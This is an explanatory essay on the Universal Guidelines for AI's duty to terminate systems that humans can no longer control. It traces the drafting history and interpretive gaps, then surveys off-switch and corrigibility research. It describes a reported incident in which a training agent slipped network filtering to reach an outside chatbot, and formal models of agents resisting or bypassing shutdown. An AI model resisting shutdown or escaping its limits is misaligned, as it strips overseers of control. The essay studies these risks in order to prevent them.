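# The duty to shut down an AI system that humans can no longer control: the termination obligation in the Universal Guidelines for AI

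## What the Universal Guidelines say about shutting down AI systems

The Universal Guidelines for Artificial Intelligence (UGAI) are twelve principles for the design and use of AI systems. The Public Voice, a coalition of civil-society organisations, released them in Brussels on 23 October 2018 with a short explanatory memorandum. Most of the principles cover matters familiar from data protection law, such as transparency, fairness and data quality. The last principle, the termination obligation, requires an institution that has set up an AI system to shut it down if people can no longer control it.

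The Guidelines have no legal force of their own. They were meant to be included in ethical standards, national law, international agreements, and the design of AI systems. The termination obligation takes up one sentence in the Guidelines and three in the memorandum, so much of its interpretation depends on the exact words and on a few other relevant passages.

### The coalition and the release

The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), a research centre in Washington that works on privacy and civil liberties, set up the coalition in 1996. According to The Public Voice, the aim was to promote public participation in decisions about the future of the internet. In practice, the coalition has mostly organised in-person meetings between non-governmental organisations (NGOs) and officials, often alongside meetings of international bodies such as the OECD.

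Marc Rotenberg, then EPIC's president, had a leading part in the Guidelines, but accounts of his role differ. *Universal Guidelines for Artificial Intelligence of EPIC* (Michael Dukakis Institute, 2018) credits him with proposing them, while *Marc Rotenberg*, a TU Wien biography, says he "helped draft" them. In *Next Steps on the U.S. AI Bill of Rights* (2021), Rotenberg and the social scientist Lorraine Kisselburgh wrote that they had helped develop the text with computer scientists and legal experts. In his *Civil society remarks* to the OECD (2018), Rotenberg mentioned "extensive consultation" with experts, human rights advocates and civil-society leaders. None of these accounts lists all the drafters or attributes principle 12 to a particular person.

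The Guidelines were released at an afternoon symposium in the Palais d'Egmont. According to The Public Voice's *AI, Ethics, and Fundamental Rights* (2018), the symposium was open only to people registered for the 40th International Conference of Data Protection and Privacy Commissioners, which began the same day. The conference is the annual meeting of the officials who enforce privacy law, and several of them spoke on the symposium's panels. Giovanni Buttarelli, the European Data Protection Supervisor, endorsed the Guidelines at the event.

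EPIC, in *Universal Guidelines for Artificial Intelligence Announced in Brussels* (2018), counted more than 150 experts and 40 NGOs among the endorsers at release, from 30 countries. They included the American Association for the Advancement of Science, the European consumer organisation BEUC and the former world chess champion Garry Kasparov. By November 2021, on Kisselburgh and Rotenberg's count, the totals had passed 300 experts and 60 organisations. These figures are decent evidence of support for the Guidelines as a package. They are weak evidence about the termination obligation, since nobody could endorse it separately. The totals are also a little soft, because anyone could sign: the list of 2018 organisations in the Center for AI and Digital Policy's *Universal Guidelines for AI* (2023) includes one from Fiji by the name of "Nn3rBi4GwJMRk". (Rotenberg founded the Center, CAIDP for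 short, which now promotes the Guidelines.)

### The clause and its three-sentence justification

EPIC sorted the twelve principles into rights, obligations and prohibitions. Individuals have two rights: to know the basis of an AI decision that concerns them and to have a person make the final determination. Institutions have eight obligations. The first seven are to make known who is responsible for a system; prevent unfair bias; evaluate the system before deploying it and answer for its decisions; ensure that those decisions are accurate, reliable and valid; maintain data quality; assess public safety risks; and secure the system against attack. The eighth is to terminate the system if humans can no longer control it. The two prohibitions bar secret profiling by any institution and general-purpose scoring of citizens by national governments.

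Principle 12 of The Public Voice's *Universal Guidelines for Artificial Intelligence* (2018) places an "affirmative obligation" on any institution that has established an AI system: it must terminate that system if human control of it is "no longer possible". In legal usage, an affirmative obligation is a duty to do something rather than to refrain. None of the other eleven principles uses the word "affirmative".

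The Public Voice's *Universal Guidelines for Artificial Intelligence Explanatory Memorandum and References* (2018) calls the termination obligation "the ultimate statement of accountability for an AI system". It explains that the duty "presumes that systems must remain within human control", and concludes that an institution should terminate a system that people can no longer keep under control.

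The memorandum states the premise without arguing for it, and does not discuss why an institution should terminate a system when it might restrict or repair it instead. Whether the justification succeeds depends on whether a presumption is enough to support it. Other parts of the memorandum partly explain what "accountability" means. They describe the duty to identify the responsible institution as the foundation of AI accountability, and the right to a human determination as a reaffirmation that people, not machines, are responsible for automated decisions. On that understanding, somebody must always answer for a system. The first sentence of the justification plausibly means that nobody can properly answer for a system that nobody can control, though the memorandum does not say so explicitly.

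The memorandum describes the core purpose of the Guidelines as promoting transparency and accountability and ensuring "that people retain control over the systems they create". Control is therefore a general aim of the document, and principle 12 covers the case where an institution has failed to secure it. The memorandum also limits all twelve principles to "those systems that impact the rights of people". The termination obligation would therefore not apply to a runaway program that affects nobody's rights, although the memorandum gives no example of this kind.

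The Universal Guidelines deliberately use the word "institution" for the public and private entities that develop and deploy AI systems. They use it instead of the more familiar "organization" to stress "the permanent, ongoing nature of the obligations". This matters more for principle 12 than for most of the others, because the duty lasts as long as the system runs, so an institution cannot discharge it once at launch.

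Principle 5, the assessment obligation, applies before a system is established. The Universal Guidelines explain that its central purpose is to determine whether an institution should establish the system at all. If the assessment finds substantial risks, such as risks to public safety or cybersecurity, the project "should not move forward". This rule is stricter than principle 12 in one respect, because substantial risk is enough to stop a project, whereas principle 12 requires an institution to end a system already in operation only when human control has become impossible.

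The memorandum also acknowledges that, with an autonomous vehicle, it would often be impossible or impractical for a human to make a decision before each automated one. In such cases, the right to a human determination means that a person must assess the outcome after a failure. Human control in principle 12 is therefore unlikely to mean human approval of every step.

Three days after the guidelines were released, EPIC submitted comments to the US National Science Foundation on the *Update to the 2016 National Artificial Intelligence Research and Development Strategic Plan* (2018). The comments extend the termination obligation beyond autonomous systems to "decision-making or decision-support systems that have been assessed". The obligation would then cover a program that only advises a judge or a loan officer. EPIC also asked for research into what level of autonomy suits a given application,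 and into tools "to determine loss of autonomy", an odd phrase that presumably refers to a loss of human control. The duty's main sponsor was therefore asking for research into how to detect the condition that triggers it.

In 2021, Kisselburgh and Rotenberg wrote that the principle behind the clause goes further than keeping a "human-in-the-loop", meaning a person who takes part in a system's decisions. They wrote that institutions which deploy AI systems must maintain control of them, and described the scope as "everything from power grid controllers to semi-autonomous weapons systems". These examples are much more serious than the employment, housing, credit and sentencing decisions in the preamble to the Guidelines. Kisselburgh and Rotenberg's examples deserve some weight because both worked on the text, but they date from three years later and none of the 2018 endorsers signed them.

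### The draft of 9 October 2018

The Public Voice's draft *Universal Guidelines for Artificial Intelligence* (2018), headed 9 October and open for comments, required an institution to terminate a system "if it will lose control of the system". The final version, released two weeks later, changed this condition but kept the rest of the sentence.

The draft and the final text differ on whose control counts. In the draft, "it" is the institution, while the final text has "human control" without saying whose. Suppose that criminals break into a company's AI system, lock the company out and run it for their own ends. The company has lost control, which is the situation the draft addressed, but humans still control the system, so the condition in the final text is not met if read literally. The memorandum gives some reason not to read it that literally, since the purpose it states is that people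 keep control of the systems *they* create, and the criminals did not create this one. Kisselburgh and Rotenberg's later wording, in which institutions maintain control, is also closer to the draft than to the published clause.

The other change concerns when the duty begins. Under the draft, an institution had to act when it "will lose" control, while it still had some. The final text applies only once control is "no longer possible". An operator who can see that the next upgrade will leave staff unable to override a system would have had to terminate it under the draft, but may wait under the final text. The final wording does cover an institution that discovers it has already lost control, which the draft, read strictly, did not. But it no longer requires institutions to act early, when they are more likely to have a working means of shutting the system down.

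Some of that preventive work appears in other principles, which are stronger in the final text than in the draft. Principle 5 now includes a general requirement to evaluate a system before deployment, which the draft lacked. The public safety principle originally required institutions only to assess risks, and the final text also requires them to "implement safety controls". The memorandum does not explain these changes or the new condition in principle 12, so it would be a mistake to infer a considered policy from them.

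The Michael Dukakis Institute reproduced the draft wording on a page that described the Guidelines as open for public sign-on. Some of the earliest endorsers may therefore have signed a version in which the duty began before humans lost control of the system.

### Earlier texts on control and kill switches

The memorandum says that the Guidelines combine well-established principles with "new principles not previously found in similar policy frameworks", but it does not identify the new ones. The termination obligation is an obvious candidate, and readers can check whether it was new against earlier documents that the drafters or the symposium organisers listed as references.

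Two years earlier, in April 2016, Japan's government distributed eight tentative principles for AI research and development at a meeting of G7 ministers in Takamatsu. The third, in the *Proposal of Discussion toward Formulation of AI R&D Guideline* by Japan's Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications, is "Ensuring controllability of the AI network system by humans". The one-page list includes no duty to shut down a system. An expert group convened by the ministry produced a fuller draft in July 2017, which Tsuchiya (2018) summarised for an international audience in *Towards AI Network Society*. Its wording was softer: developers should "pay attention to the controllability of AI systems", under non-binding soft law intended to avoid burdening them excessively. Tsuchiya's slides give each principle in one line and omit the draft's comments, so they are evidence only for the headline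 principle.

The Future of Life Institute's *Asilomar AI Principles* (2017) came out of a conference on beneficial AI held that year and have attracted thousands of signatures. Two of the 23 principles are relevant. Principle 16 leaves it to humans to choose "how and whether to delegate decisions to AI systems". Principle 22 requires "strict safety and control measures" for systems designed to improve or copy themselves in a way that could rapidly escalate. Shutdown might well be one of these measures, but the text does not mention it or specify what should happen if the measures fail.

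A third item on the memorandum's reference list, the first version of *Ethically Aligned Design* (2016), comes closer. In it, IEEE, the engineers' professional association, recommended that teams working on highly capable AI make their systems "corrigible", a term from technical safety research. IEEE explained this as being "amenable to shutdown and modification by the operators" and at least not resisting them. It also wanted organisations to set up review boards, and it suggested "a failure of corrigibility" as one of the events that should trigger a special review. This earlier framework therefore proposed that experts review a failure of control, but it did not oblige anyone to terminate the system.

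The European Parliament's *Civil Law Rules on Robotics*, a resolution adopted on 16 February 2017, has the most explicit language of all. The memorandum's references omit it, though the reading list for the Brussels symposium includes the Parliament's recommendations on the subject. The Parliament considered it essential to "guarantee that humans have control over intelligent machines at all times". Under a model licence in the annex, designers should build in "obvious opt-out mechanisms (kill switches)", so far as these are "consistent with reasonable design objectives". The accompanying voluntary code of conduct for engineers treats reversibility, the ability to undo a robot's actions, as a necessary condition of controllability. The resolution also provides that research should be suspended or discontinued when an ethics committee finds that researchers are conducting a study unethically,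 but this rule does not cover loss of control over a machine.

The claim to novelty holds against these texts, but only in a narrow form. Calls for human control were common by October 2018, and both IEEE and the Parliament had already asked designers to make shutdown possible. But none of the provisions quoted here requires the institution to carry out the shutdown once control has failed. This comparison covers only four sets of documents, and the comments in the Japanese draft could narrow the gap further.

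The Parliament's licence for designers goes further than the Guidelines in one respect, because it requires the switch. The Guidelines oblige an institution to terminate a system but do not expressly oblige anyone to build the means of doing so. The nearest provision, the "safety controls" of principle 8, covers only AI systems that direct or control physical devices.

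## What the obligation requires, and where its wording is unclear

The memorandum's three sentences move from accountability to control and then to termination, without stating the steps in between. Principle 5 supplies one of those steps by making institutions responsible for the decisions of their AI systems. With that step added, the argument might run as follows, although the memorandum never sets it out in this form.

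1. An institution must answer for what its AI systems decide.
2. It can answer only for a system that people control.
3. So when people can no longer control a system, nobody can answer for it.
4. No AI system should run unless somebody can answer for it.
5. So the institution must end the system.

### Testing the argument

Principle 5 and the preamble both clearly support the claim that institutions must answer for their systems. The preamble, by The Public Voice, places "primary responsibility" on the institutions that "fund, develop, and deploy" AI systems.

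The link between being responsible for a system and controlling it is much weaker. The law often holds people responsible for things they do not control. Under strict liability, which requires no proof of fault, the keeper of an escaped tiger usually has to pay for the injuries it causes, and losing control of the animal is no defence. Principle 5 likewise makes no exception for a system that humans can no longer control, so under the Guidelines the institution remains responsible for that system's decisions.

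A defender could reply that answering for a system involves more than paying for the damage. Work on "meaningful human control" gives this some support. The idea comes from the debate on autonomous weapons, and it holds that people should keep enough control over a machine to bear moral responsibility for what it does. Cavalcante Siebert, Lupetti and colleagues (2021), in *Meaningful human control*, argue that a person's responsibility should match their ability and authority to control the system. It would be unfair, for instance, to blame a driver whose automated car gave them no time to react. But this argument mainly protects individuals, because a company that chose to run the system has a much weaker complaint about unfairness. Once the company has lost control, it cannot prevent the next harm. That is a good reason to stop a dangerous system, but it rests on preventing harm rather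 than on accountability.

It is also unclear whether an institution must terminate a system that it could instead suspend for repair or bring back under control by cutting its network access. The duty begins when control is "no longer possible", so the best reading is that it does not apply while repair or restriction would restore control. This makes termination a last resort, which seems sensible, but the memorandum does not state this.

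Somebody might also reject the idea that every system needs human control. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (Chin, Chiodo and colleagues, 2026) defines control as the ability to set plausibly attainable goals and reliably achieve them. On this definition, people might keep control of what they care about, such as a reliable food supply, without directly controlling the AI systems involved. The memorandum presumes that every system needs human control, and gives no argument that would persuade a reader who would tolerate an uncontrolled system that is useful, harmless so far and well insured. It makes a decent case for terminating uncontrolled systems that threaten people's rights or safety, but its case for terminating other uncontrolled systems rests almost entirely on that presumption.

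### Who has to act

The memorandum's phrase "develop and deploy" leaves unclear whether one institution must do both, and who must act when one company supplies a system and another runs it. Principle 12 narrows the group to an institution that has "established" the system, while the two prohibitions apply to anyone who would "establish or maintain" a secret profile or a citizen score. Read strictly, the termination obligation therefore exempts an agency that maintains a system its predecessor established, though this exemption is probably a drafting accident.

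The most workable reading is that each institution must terminate what it established. A hospital that buys a diagnostic tool has established its own use and can end it, while the vendor has established the product and can withdraw it from every customer. Neither can do the other's part, so a serious loss of control may require both to act.

### What counts as human control

The memorandum's remark on autonomous vehicles implies that human control cannot require a human decision before every action. *Guideline for Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence* (Poretschkin, Schmitz et al., 2023) sorts AI applications into four levels of autonomy and reserves the label "human control" for those that cannot take further action without a user's confirmation. An email spam filter falls outside that level. At the most autonomous level are robot vacuum cleaners, where people decide little more than whether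 to use them. If the obligation used "human control" in this sense, institutions would have to terminate their spam filters, which nobody can have intended.

The literature on meaningful human control sets a more demanding standard. Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues adopt two conditions from earlier philosophical work. The "tracking" condition requires a system to respond to the human moral reasons that matter in the circumstances. The "tracing" condition requires at least one person who designs or interacts with the system to have a proper moral and technical understanding of it. Liu and Xu (2025), in *Human-controllable AI*, likewise require understanding, effective intervention and traceable responsibility, and say that authority to operate a system is not enough. They acknowledge that meaningful human control has no universally accepted definition.

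If failing this standard counts as losing human control, principle 12 would require shutting down many opaque AI systems now in use. In one of Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues' scenarios, an employer uses AI to score video interviews, and neither the employer nor the candidates receive an explanation of the scores. The employer could switch the system off at any time, but probably no one there understands it well enough to satisfy the tracing condition.

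A middle position is to treat control as the ability to direct, correct or limit what a system does while it runs. This can be called operational control, to distinguish it from shutdown power, the ability to stop the system altogether. It requires more than an off switch but less than full understanding of the system. Even with this definition, the clause does not specify whose control matters or at what level. Chin and colleagues point out that control is relative to both, so one group may have lost control of a situation while another still has it.

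### "No longer possible"

Taken literally, "no longer possible" is an extreme condition. *The Loss of Control Playbook* (Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues, 2025) reviews definitions of loss of control and finds no consensus, including on whether people might regain control. It proposes three degrees. "Deviation" causes some harm but is relatively easy to contain. "Bounded" loss of control does great damage and is difficult to contain, though containment is still possible, perhaps at great cost. "Strict" loss of control is permanent and maximally severe, such as human extinction. If "no longer possible" excludes everything that is merely difficult or costly, only strict loss of control clearly qualifies, and by then there may be no institution left to shut the system down.

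Two widely used definitions set different thresholds for loss of control. *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (2025) quotes both. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI refers to people losing the ability to "reliably direct, modify, or shut down a model", while the International AI Safety Report requires "no clear path to regaining control". Because of the word "reliably", an operator whose corrections work half the time has lost control under the EU wording, but not under the report's, since control plainly remains possible.

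The clause is even harder to apply to gradual change. *Signals in the Noise* (2026) distinguishes loss of control that happens at a threshold from loss that builds up through drift and dependency. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026) describes a "passive" form, in which people delegate important decisions because of competitive pressure or strong trust in the systems. Staff could often still intervene if they tried. The duty might therefore never begin, because control remains possible even though nobody exercises it.

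A more useful reading would be that the duty applies when the institution cannot restore control by reasonable means before serious harm occurs. This stretches the word "possible", but lawyers often read impossibility in a practical sense, and under the stricter reading the clause would almost never apply.

### What counts as termination

An institution could terminate a system by stopping one deployment, by withdrawing the underlying model from all users, or by deleting the model's weights, the numbers produced by training that the model needs to run. The clause refers to "the system", which suggests the whole of what was deployed. If a bank loses control of a lending tool, shutting down the tool would normally be enough, and deleting a general-purpose model that thousands of other customers use would be excessive. But if the fault lies in the model, stopping one deployment leaves the same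 fault in the others.

The word also suggests permanence. Newer proposals include milder steps. According to TechTarget, a US bill of July 2026 would require developers of certain powerful systems to be able to throttle, suspend or shut them down. Principle 12 includes no milder steps and no rule on restarting. It seems reasonable to infer that an institution may pause a system while it finds out whether humans can regain control, and that relaunching a terminated system counts as a new deployment, which needs a fresh evaluation under principle 5.

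### Shutting down what is out of control

The largest difficulty comes from reading these terms together literally. An institution that has lost every means of influencing a system cannot shut it down, so it cannot fulfil the obligation. But if it can still shut the system down, people seem to retain the most important kind of control, and the obligation does not yet apply.

The distinction between operational control and shutdown power offers one solution. The duty would apply when staff can no longer direct or correct a system but can still shut it down. This reading fits well with the memorandum, which distinguishes remaining within human control from being terminated. But it gives "control" a narrower meaning than many people would expect, and narrower than the European definition, which counts shutdown as one of the abilities people can lose. The clause would also have no practical use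 in the worst case, where people cannot shut the system down either, perhaps because it obstructs the attempt.

Alternatively, the duty might begin once an institution can foresee losing control. The draft wording supports this reading, but the final text omits that wording. This reading would also require a threshold for how likely the loss must be. With a low threshold, institutions would have to shut down many systems that would never have escaped control. With a high one, they could again act too late.

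The clause may also imply an earlier duty to maintain the ability to shut the system down, since whoever must do something must normally keep the means of doing it. On this reading, an institution breaches principle 12 when it lets that ability lapse, even if the system never misbehaves. The memorandum's emphasis on ongoing obligations supports this reading. But principle 8 limits its safety controls to systems that run physical devices, which suggests that the drafters did not mean to require a shutdown switch for every system. The implied duty would also be burdensome, because it would apply to every covered system from its first day. The *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026), the bill before the US House of Representatives, makes a duty of this kind explicit for certain entities.

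The operational control reading seems to fit the published wording best. But it achieves little without the implied duty to keep the off switch working, because an institution that has neglected the switch won't be able to shut the system down when it needs to. The foreseeable loss reading makes the most practical sense but has the least support in the final text.

### Four cases

Suppose that a welfare agency uses an AI system to score benefit claims, and that its staff can neither explain the scores nor correct them. The agency has lost operational control, so the duty applies, and it can comply because it still has the power to shut the system down and go back to caseworkers. But if the vendor could repair the system for a large fee, control is still possible on the strict reading, and the agency could keep scoring claimants while it negotiated. If nobody could ever explain or correct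 the scores, the words "no longer" don't fit, because control never existed, and the agency should have rejected the system at the evaluation stage.

The obligation is harder to apply when the shutdown itself could cause harm. If an AI system adjusts a hospital's ventilators and staff can no longer override its settings, switching it off at once could kill patients. A power-grid controller raises the same problem for a whole region. Sienicki and Sienicki (2026), in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, observe that an organisation may keep both legal authority and physical access to a system and still find it hard to intervene, because it has no workable alternative. Principle 12 contains no exception for harmful shutdowns, but it sets no deadline either, and the memorandum by The Public Voice insists that "above all else, these systems should do no harm". This leaves room for the hospital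 to move patients to manual care before it shuts the system down. It does not clearly permit the hospital to keep the system indefinitely just because replacing it would be inconvenient.

The clause works worst for a model whose weights anyone can download. The developer can delete its own copies and stop offering the model, but it cannot recall copies on other people's machines. As Sienicki and Sienicki note, stopping one instance ends the wider activity only if the other instances depend on it or somebody can interrupt them too. Each person who runs a copy may still control it, in which case "human control" persists and the published clause does not apply, even though the developer has permanently lost control. The draft's test was whether the institution itself would lose control, so it might have prevented the release. An implied duty to preserve the power to shut the system down might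 also have prevented it. But such a duty would be a major restriction on open release, and the endorsers of a one-sentence principle probably did not mean to adopt it.

In September 2026, the AI developer OpenAI partly lost control of an AI agent in training. *OpenAI took 2.5 hours to stop an AI agent that got online* (Stan, 2026) reports that the agent used a gap in network filtering to send questions to an outside chatbot. Monitoring raised an alert about 12 minutes after the first successful query, and a staff member acknowledged it three minutes later. The run should then have stopped automatically but did not. About two and a half hours passed between the alert and the moment when staff halted the run manually. *OpenAI pauses training a second time after saying its AI agents escaped* (Kahn, 2026) reports that upgrades made after an earlier breach had proved insufficient.

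The agent had escaped one of its limits, but staff could still halt it, and better filtering might have restored the limit. Under the published wording, human control was probably still possible, so the duty to terminate never applied. OpenAI still came close to terminating the system when it ended the run and said it would not resume training that model. The delay is more worrying, because a shutdown power that takes hours to use may be adequate for an agent querying a chatbot but useless against one doing rapid damage.

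### Turning the clause into procedures

Abhishek Gupta's *Bridging the intention-action gap in the Universal Guidelines on AI* (2023) is the most direct attempt to make the clause workable. It lists technical and organisational measures for each principle. For termination, Gupta recommends that institutions have remote deactivation switches, redundancy to fall back on, defined conditions for deactivation, monitoring for those conditions, a team to evaluate risks and harms, and documentation of the procedure. Maintaining the ability to deactivate comes first on the list, so Gupta in effect adopts the implied duty to preserve shutdown power. Gupta also replaces "terminate" with "deactivate", which sounds reversible, and does not limit deactivation to cases where humans have lost control of the system.

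Gupta names three obstacles: comprehensive triggers are difficult to define, deactivation can degrade services, and institutions are reluctant to limit their systems. The commentary gives each a single line and no solution. Poretschkin and colleagues' AI Assessment Catalog, whose German original dates from July 2021, already contained fuller answers. This guide for developers and auditors calls for documented shutdown scenarios.

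Under the catalogue, developers work through situations in which they would have to shut down all or part of an application, including injury, property damage, and violations of personal rights or autonomy, but there is no complete definition of what triggers a shutdown. One explicit example is discrimination that they cannot resolve immediately, which would cover many faulty benefits systems without the need to establish whether humans can still control them. For each situation, developers record the reasons for the shutdown, its priority, who carries it out and how, and the expected effects. This is more practical than a general formula, but it does not help with failures that nobody anticipated.

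The catalogue deals with degraded services more convincingly. Developers must compare the consequences of a shutdown with the damage that continued operation might cause. They must plan for short-term, mid-term and permanent shutdowns, and for stopping individual functions. They must also check which other components and business processes depend on the application, and prepare substitutes. The hospital would therefore have arranged manual care before the emergency. Applications with high safety requirements need a stop function that overrides all other functions and stays active until somebody explicitly resets it.

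The catalogue helps least when an organisation is reluctant to shut a system down. Under it, developers should assign responsibility for shutdown to named people or roles, and document how far a complaint can lead to an enforceable shutdown. An auditor can check those documents, but the organisation still decides whether to shut the system down, and may lose money if it does.

Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes* (2026) describes a newer procedure at OpenAI, in which an AI monitor alerts staff when an agent appears to be doing something dangerous. Staff must pause the activity unless they identify a false alarm within 30 minutes. They therefore have to pause when they are unsure, even without proof that control is lost. Axios published its account ten days before the September incident. If the 30-minute rule applied to that training run, staff missed the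 deadline by about two hours.

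## How the duty compares with off-switch and corrigibility research

The termination obligation sets out when an institution must stop an AI system. Researchers who work on off switches and corrigibility study how to build systems that let people stop them. The obligation depends on this work, because an institution cannot comply if the system can block its own shutdown. Even if the system allows shutdown, the obligation is still needed because somebody has to decide to stop it.

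A system does not need a fear of death to resist being switched off. Most goals are easier to achieve while running, so a system that pursues almost any goal has some reason to stay on. The computer scientist Stuart Russell's example is a robot sent to fetch coffee, which it can't do if it's dead. (Words like "prefer" in this literature describe what a system would choose, and imply nothing about feelings.)

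### The off-switch game

Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016), in *The Off-Switch Game*, turned this problem into a game between a human and a robot. The robot is considering an action that would be worth some amount, U, to the human. It aims to do what is best for the human but is unsure what U is. It has three options:

- act at once without asking, which yields U;
- switch itself off, which yields 0;
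- announce the action and wait, so that the human can either allow it or switch the robot off.

A rational human allows the action only if U is positive, so the expected value of waiting is E[max(U, 0)]. A robot that decides alone can either act, with expected value E[U], or switch off, with value 0, so it can expect at most max(E[U], 0). Waiting is never worse than deciding alone, and it is better whenever the robot thinks U could be either positive or negative.

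Suppose the robot assigns a 60% probability to U = +10 and a 40% probability to U = −10. Acting is worth 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 10 = 2, and switching off is worth 0. Waiting for the human to decide is worth 0.6 × 10 = 6, because the human switches the robot off when U is −10, so the robot does better by leaving the off switch working.

People make mistakes, though. If the human chooses wrongly with probability p, waiting is worth 0.6 × 10 × (1 − p) − 0.4 × 10 × p, or 6 − 10p. Once p exceeds 0.4, this is less than 2, the value of acting without permission, so the robot prefers to act. The threshold equals the robot's own chance of being wrong if it acts, as it does whenever the possible gain and loss are the same size. A robot that is 99% sure its action is good would therefore ignore a human who errs more than 1% of the time.

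A robot that is certain of U, the value of its action, gains nothing by waiting for human approval. If it knows that U is +10, acting yields 10, while waiting yields 10 − 10p, where p is the probability that the human wrongly switches it off. Any chance of this error is enough to make the robot bypass the switch.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues used a more realistic model of error, in which people make fewer mistakes when more is at stake, but the trade-off is similar. They did not think a machine should always defer. For example, they argued that it would be irresponsible for a self-driving car taking an unaccompanied toddler to preschool to show the child a big red off switch. Principle 12 has no exception for such cases, and applies even if the system's judgement is better than the institution's staff's.

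The game also depends on the robot having the right overall aim and treating the human's choice as evidence about how to pursue it. A year earlier, in *Corrigibility*, Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues (2015) doubted that uncertainty would be enough. They imagined a system built to maximise people's inner satisfaction, whose programmers expect to correct it by telling it they are dissatisfied. The system might be unsure whether opiates or stimulants satisfy people more, but it would still resist anyone who tried to switch it off to stop it drugging people. This is because it has no doubts about the method its programmers gave it for finding out what is good, which is where they made their mistake.

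### Corrigibility and the shutdown button

Soares and colleagues called a system corrigible if it cooperates with what its creators regard as a correction. Such a system at least tolerates attempts to alter it or turn it off, and does not deceive or manipulate its programmers. It also tends to repair broken safety measures, or at least report them, and it preserves people's ability to correct it when it changes itself or builds new systems.

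As a small test case, they considered a system with a shutdown button. They looked for a utility function, a numerical score that the system tries to maximise, that would meet five requirements:

1. The system shuts down if someone presses the button.
2. It has no incentive to stop people from pressing the button.
3. It has no incentive to press the button itself or to make someone else press it.
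4. It builds other systems only if they also obey shutdown commands.
5. Otherwise, it pursues its normal goal.

The second and third requirements are hard to meet together. If shutdown scores lower than continuing to run, the system has an incentive to prevent people from pressing the shutdown button. If it scores higher, the system has an incentive to get people to press the button, perhaps by doing something harmful.

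*Utility indifference* (Armstrong, 2010) suggested making the system indifferent between carrying on and shutting down. In Soares and colleagues' version, the designers add a correction to the shutdown score. The correction is the system's expected score if nobody presses the button, minus its expected shutdown score if somebody does. If the system's expected scores are 100 for carrying on and 20 for shutting down, the correction is 80, and both outcomes are worth 100. The system will then not sacrifice any of its normal goal to change the chance that somebody presses the button.

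Soares and colleagues proved that this system shuts down on command, but they also found two serious faults. One is that it won't make any sacrifice to preserve its shutdown behaviour, because the correction compensates it for whatever it would lose in a shutdown. If it is writing software for construction machinery, and making the machines obey the button takes any extra effort, it will leave that feature out.

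The other fault is that the system plans as though nobody will ever press the button. Imagine that a coin toss will give it 10 for heads and nothing for tails. If it only watches, it expects 5. But it could build an arm that presses the button if the coin lands tails. The button would then stay unpressed only if the coin landed heads, so the system, assuming no press, expects heads and values this plan at 10. In a more powerful system, the same reasoning could favour destructive acts after any disappointment, to provoke a shutdown. Soares and colleagues thought that a different method of reasoning about choices might fix this fault, but considered the first fault harder to fix.

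They also pointed out that "shut down" is difficult to define. A system that is constructing a building might endanger people nearby if it released all its machinery at once. Dismantling everything it had started could take days, and part of the system would have to keep running during that time. Principle 12 also doesn't specify what "shut down" would mean for an AI system that adjusts ventilators in a hospital.

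In 2016, Laurent Orseau and Stuart Armstrong extended the indifference approach to systems that learn over many steps, and called this "safe interruptibility". The concern is that a system people repeatedly interrupt may learn to avoid interruptions. *Quantifying stability of non-power-seeking in artificial agents* (2024) describes the aim as agents that do not resist human changes to their actions, which can include shutting them down.

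### Newer formal results

In *The shutdown problem*, Thornley (2024) proved three theorems that show how widespread the difficulty of keeping a useful system from interfering with its shutdown button is. Under fairly innocuous conditions, a system that prefers to keep running will try to prevent people from pressing the button, and one that prefers shutdown will try to get it pressed. Systems that distinguish between outcomes finely enough to be useful will often have one of these preferences. The more patient a system is, the more it will sacrifice now to influence whether the button is pressed later. This is a problem for designers because a system needs patience to carry out long tasks.

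In *Shutdownable Agents through POST-Agency*, Thornley (2025) proposes training systems to have no preference about how long they run. Such a system can prefer one course of events to another only if both last equally long. Thornley proves that, under some further conditions, the system never gives up anything it values merely to change when it shuts down.

One of Thornley's examples is a system that cares only about making paperclips. It can allow people to shut it down or spend one paperclip's worth of effort on resisting. Resistance makes a late shutdown much more likely:

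| | Paperclips if shut down early | Paperclips if shut down late | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Allow | 1 (90% chance) | 3 (10% chance) | 1.2 |
| Resist | 0 (10% chance) | 2 (90% chance) | 1.8 |

A system that maximised its average number of paperclips would resist shutdown. Thornley's system compares only outcomes in which shutdown comes at the same time. Allowing shutdown gives it more paperclips than resisting does, whether shutdown comes early (1 rather than 0) or late (3 rather than 2), so it doesn't resist.

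The proof covers only situations where resistance has a drawback of this kind. Thornley thinks nearly all situations qualify, because resisting takes time, energy or computing power, but discusses some exceptions. A system might build its paperclip factory on top of the only shutdown button because that is the most convenient site. It might also treat successful resistance as evidence of its power, and so expect to make many more paperclips afterwards. Thornley would address the first problem by having several ways to shut the system down. In the second case, Thornley expects the system to devote so few resources to resisting that the attempt would almost certainly fail.

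*Towards shutdownable agents* reports an early test of this proposal on two small language models. Training reduced the average probability that a model would give something up to influence its shutdown time from 0.62 to 0.30 for one model and from 0.42 to 0.23 for the other. The results are encouraging, but the models were answering multiple-choice questions, and both probabilities are still far from the "never" in Thornley's proof.

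*Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (Nayebi, 2025) gives a system five separate goals in strict order of priority: defer to people, keep the off switch working, tell the truth, avoid irreversible effects, and do its task. The goals are weighted so that success at the task can never make up for a failure to defer. Nayebi proves that in a one-step off-switch game this system always waits for the human. Over many steps, the probability that it breaks the rules has an upper limit that depends on how accurately it has learned the goals and how well it plans.

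In the worked example, if the human errs half the time, waiting is worth 6 − 5 = 1 and acting is worth 2, so the original robot acts. Nayebi's system still waits, and it does so even if the human errs 70% of the time, when the expected result is a loss of 1. Nayebi proves the general point that corrigibility and benefit to people are logically independent. To show that people do benefit, Nayebi has to assume "vigilance", meaning that the human switches the system off whenever stopping is expected to be better than continuing.

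Nayebi's work also includes a "control meter", which rises as the system takes risky actions and lets designers penalise late shutdowns. It represents gradual loss of control better than the clause's all-or-nothing phrase "no longer possible". Nayebi further proves that no general procedure can determine whether an arbitrary system, such as one that a hacker has altered, will ever stop being corrigible, although checks over a limited number of steps are feasible. An institution therefore can't rely on a single test at launch to show that a system will always accept shutdown, which supports the memorandum's emphasis on ongoing obligations.

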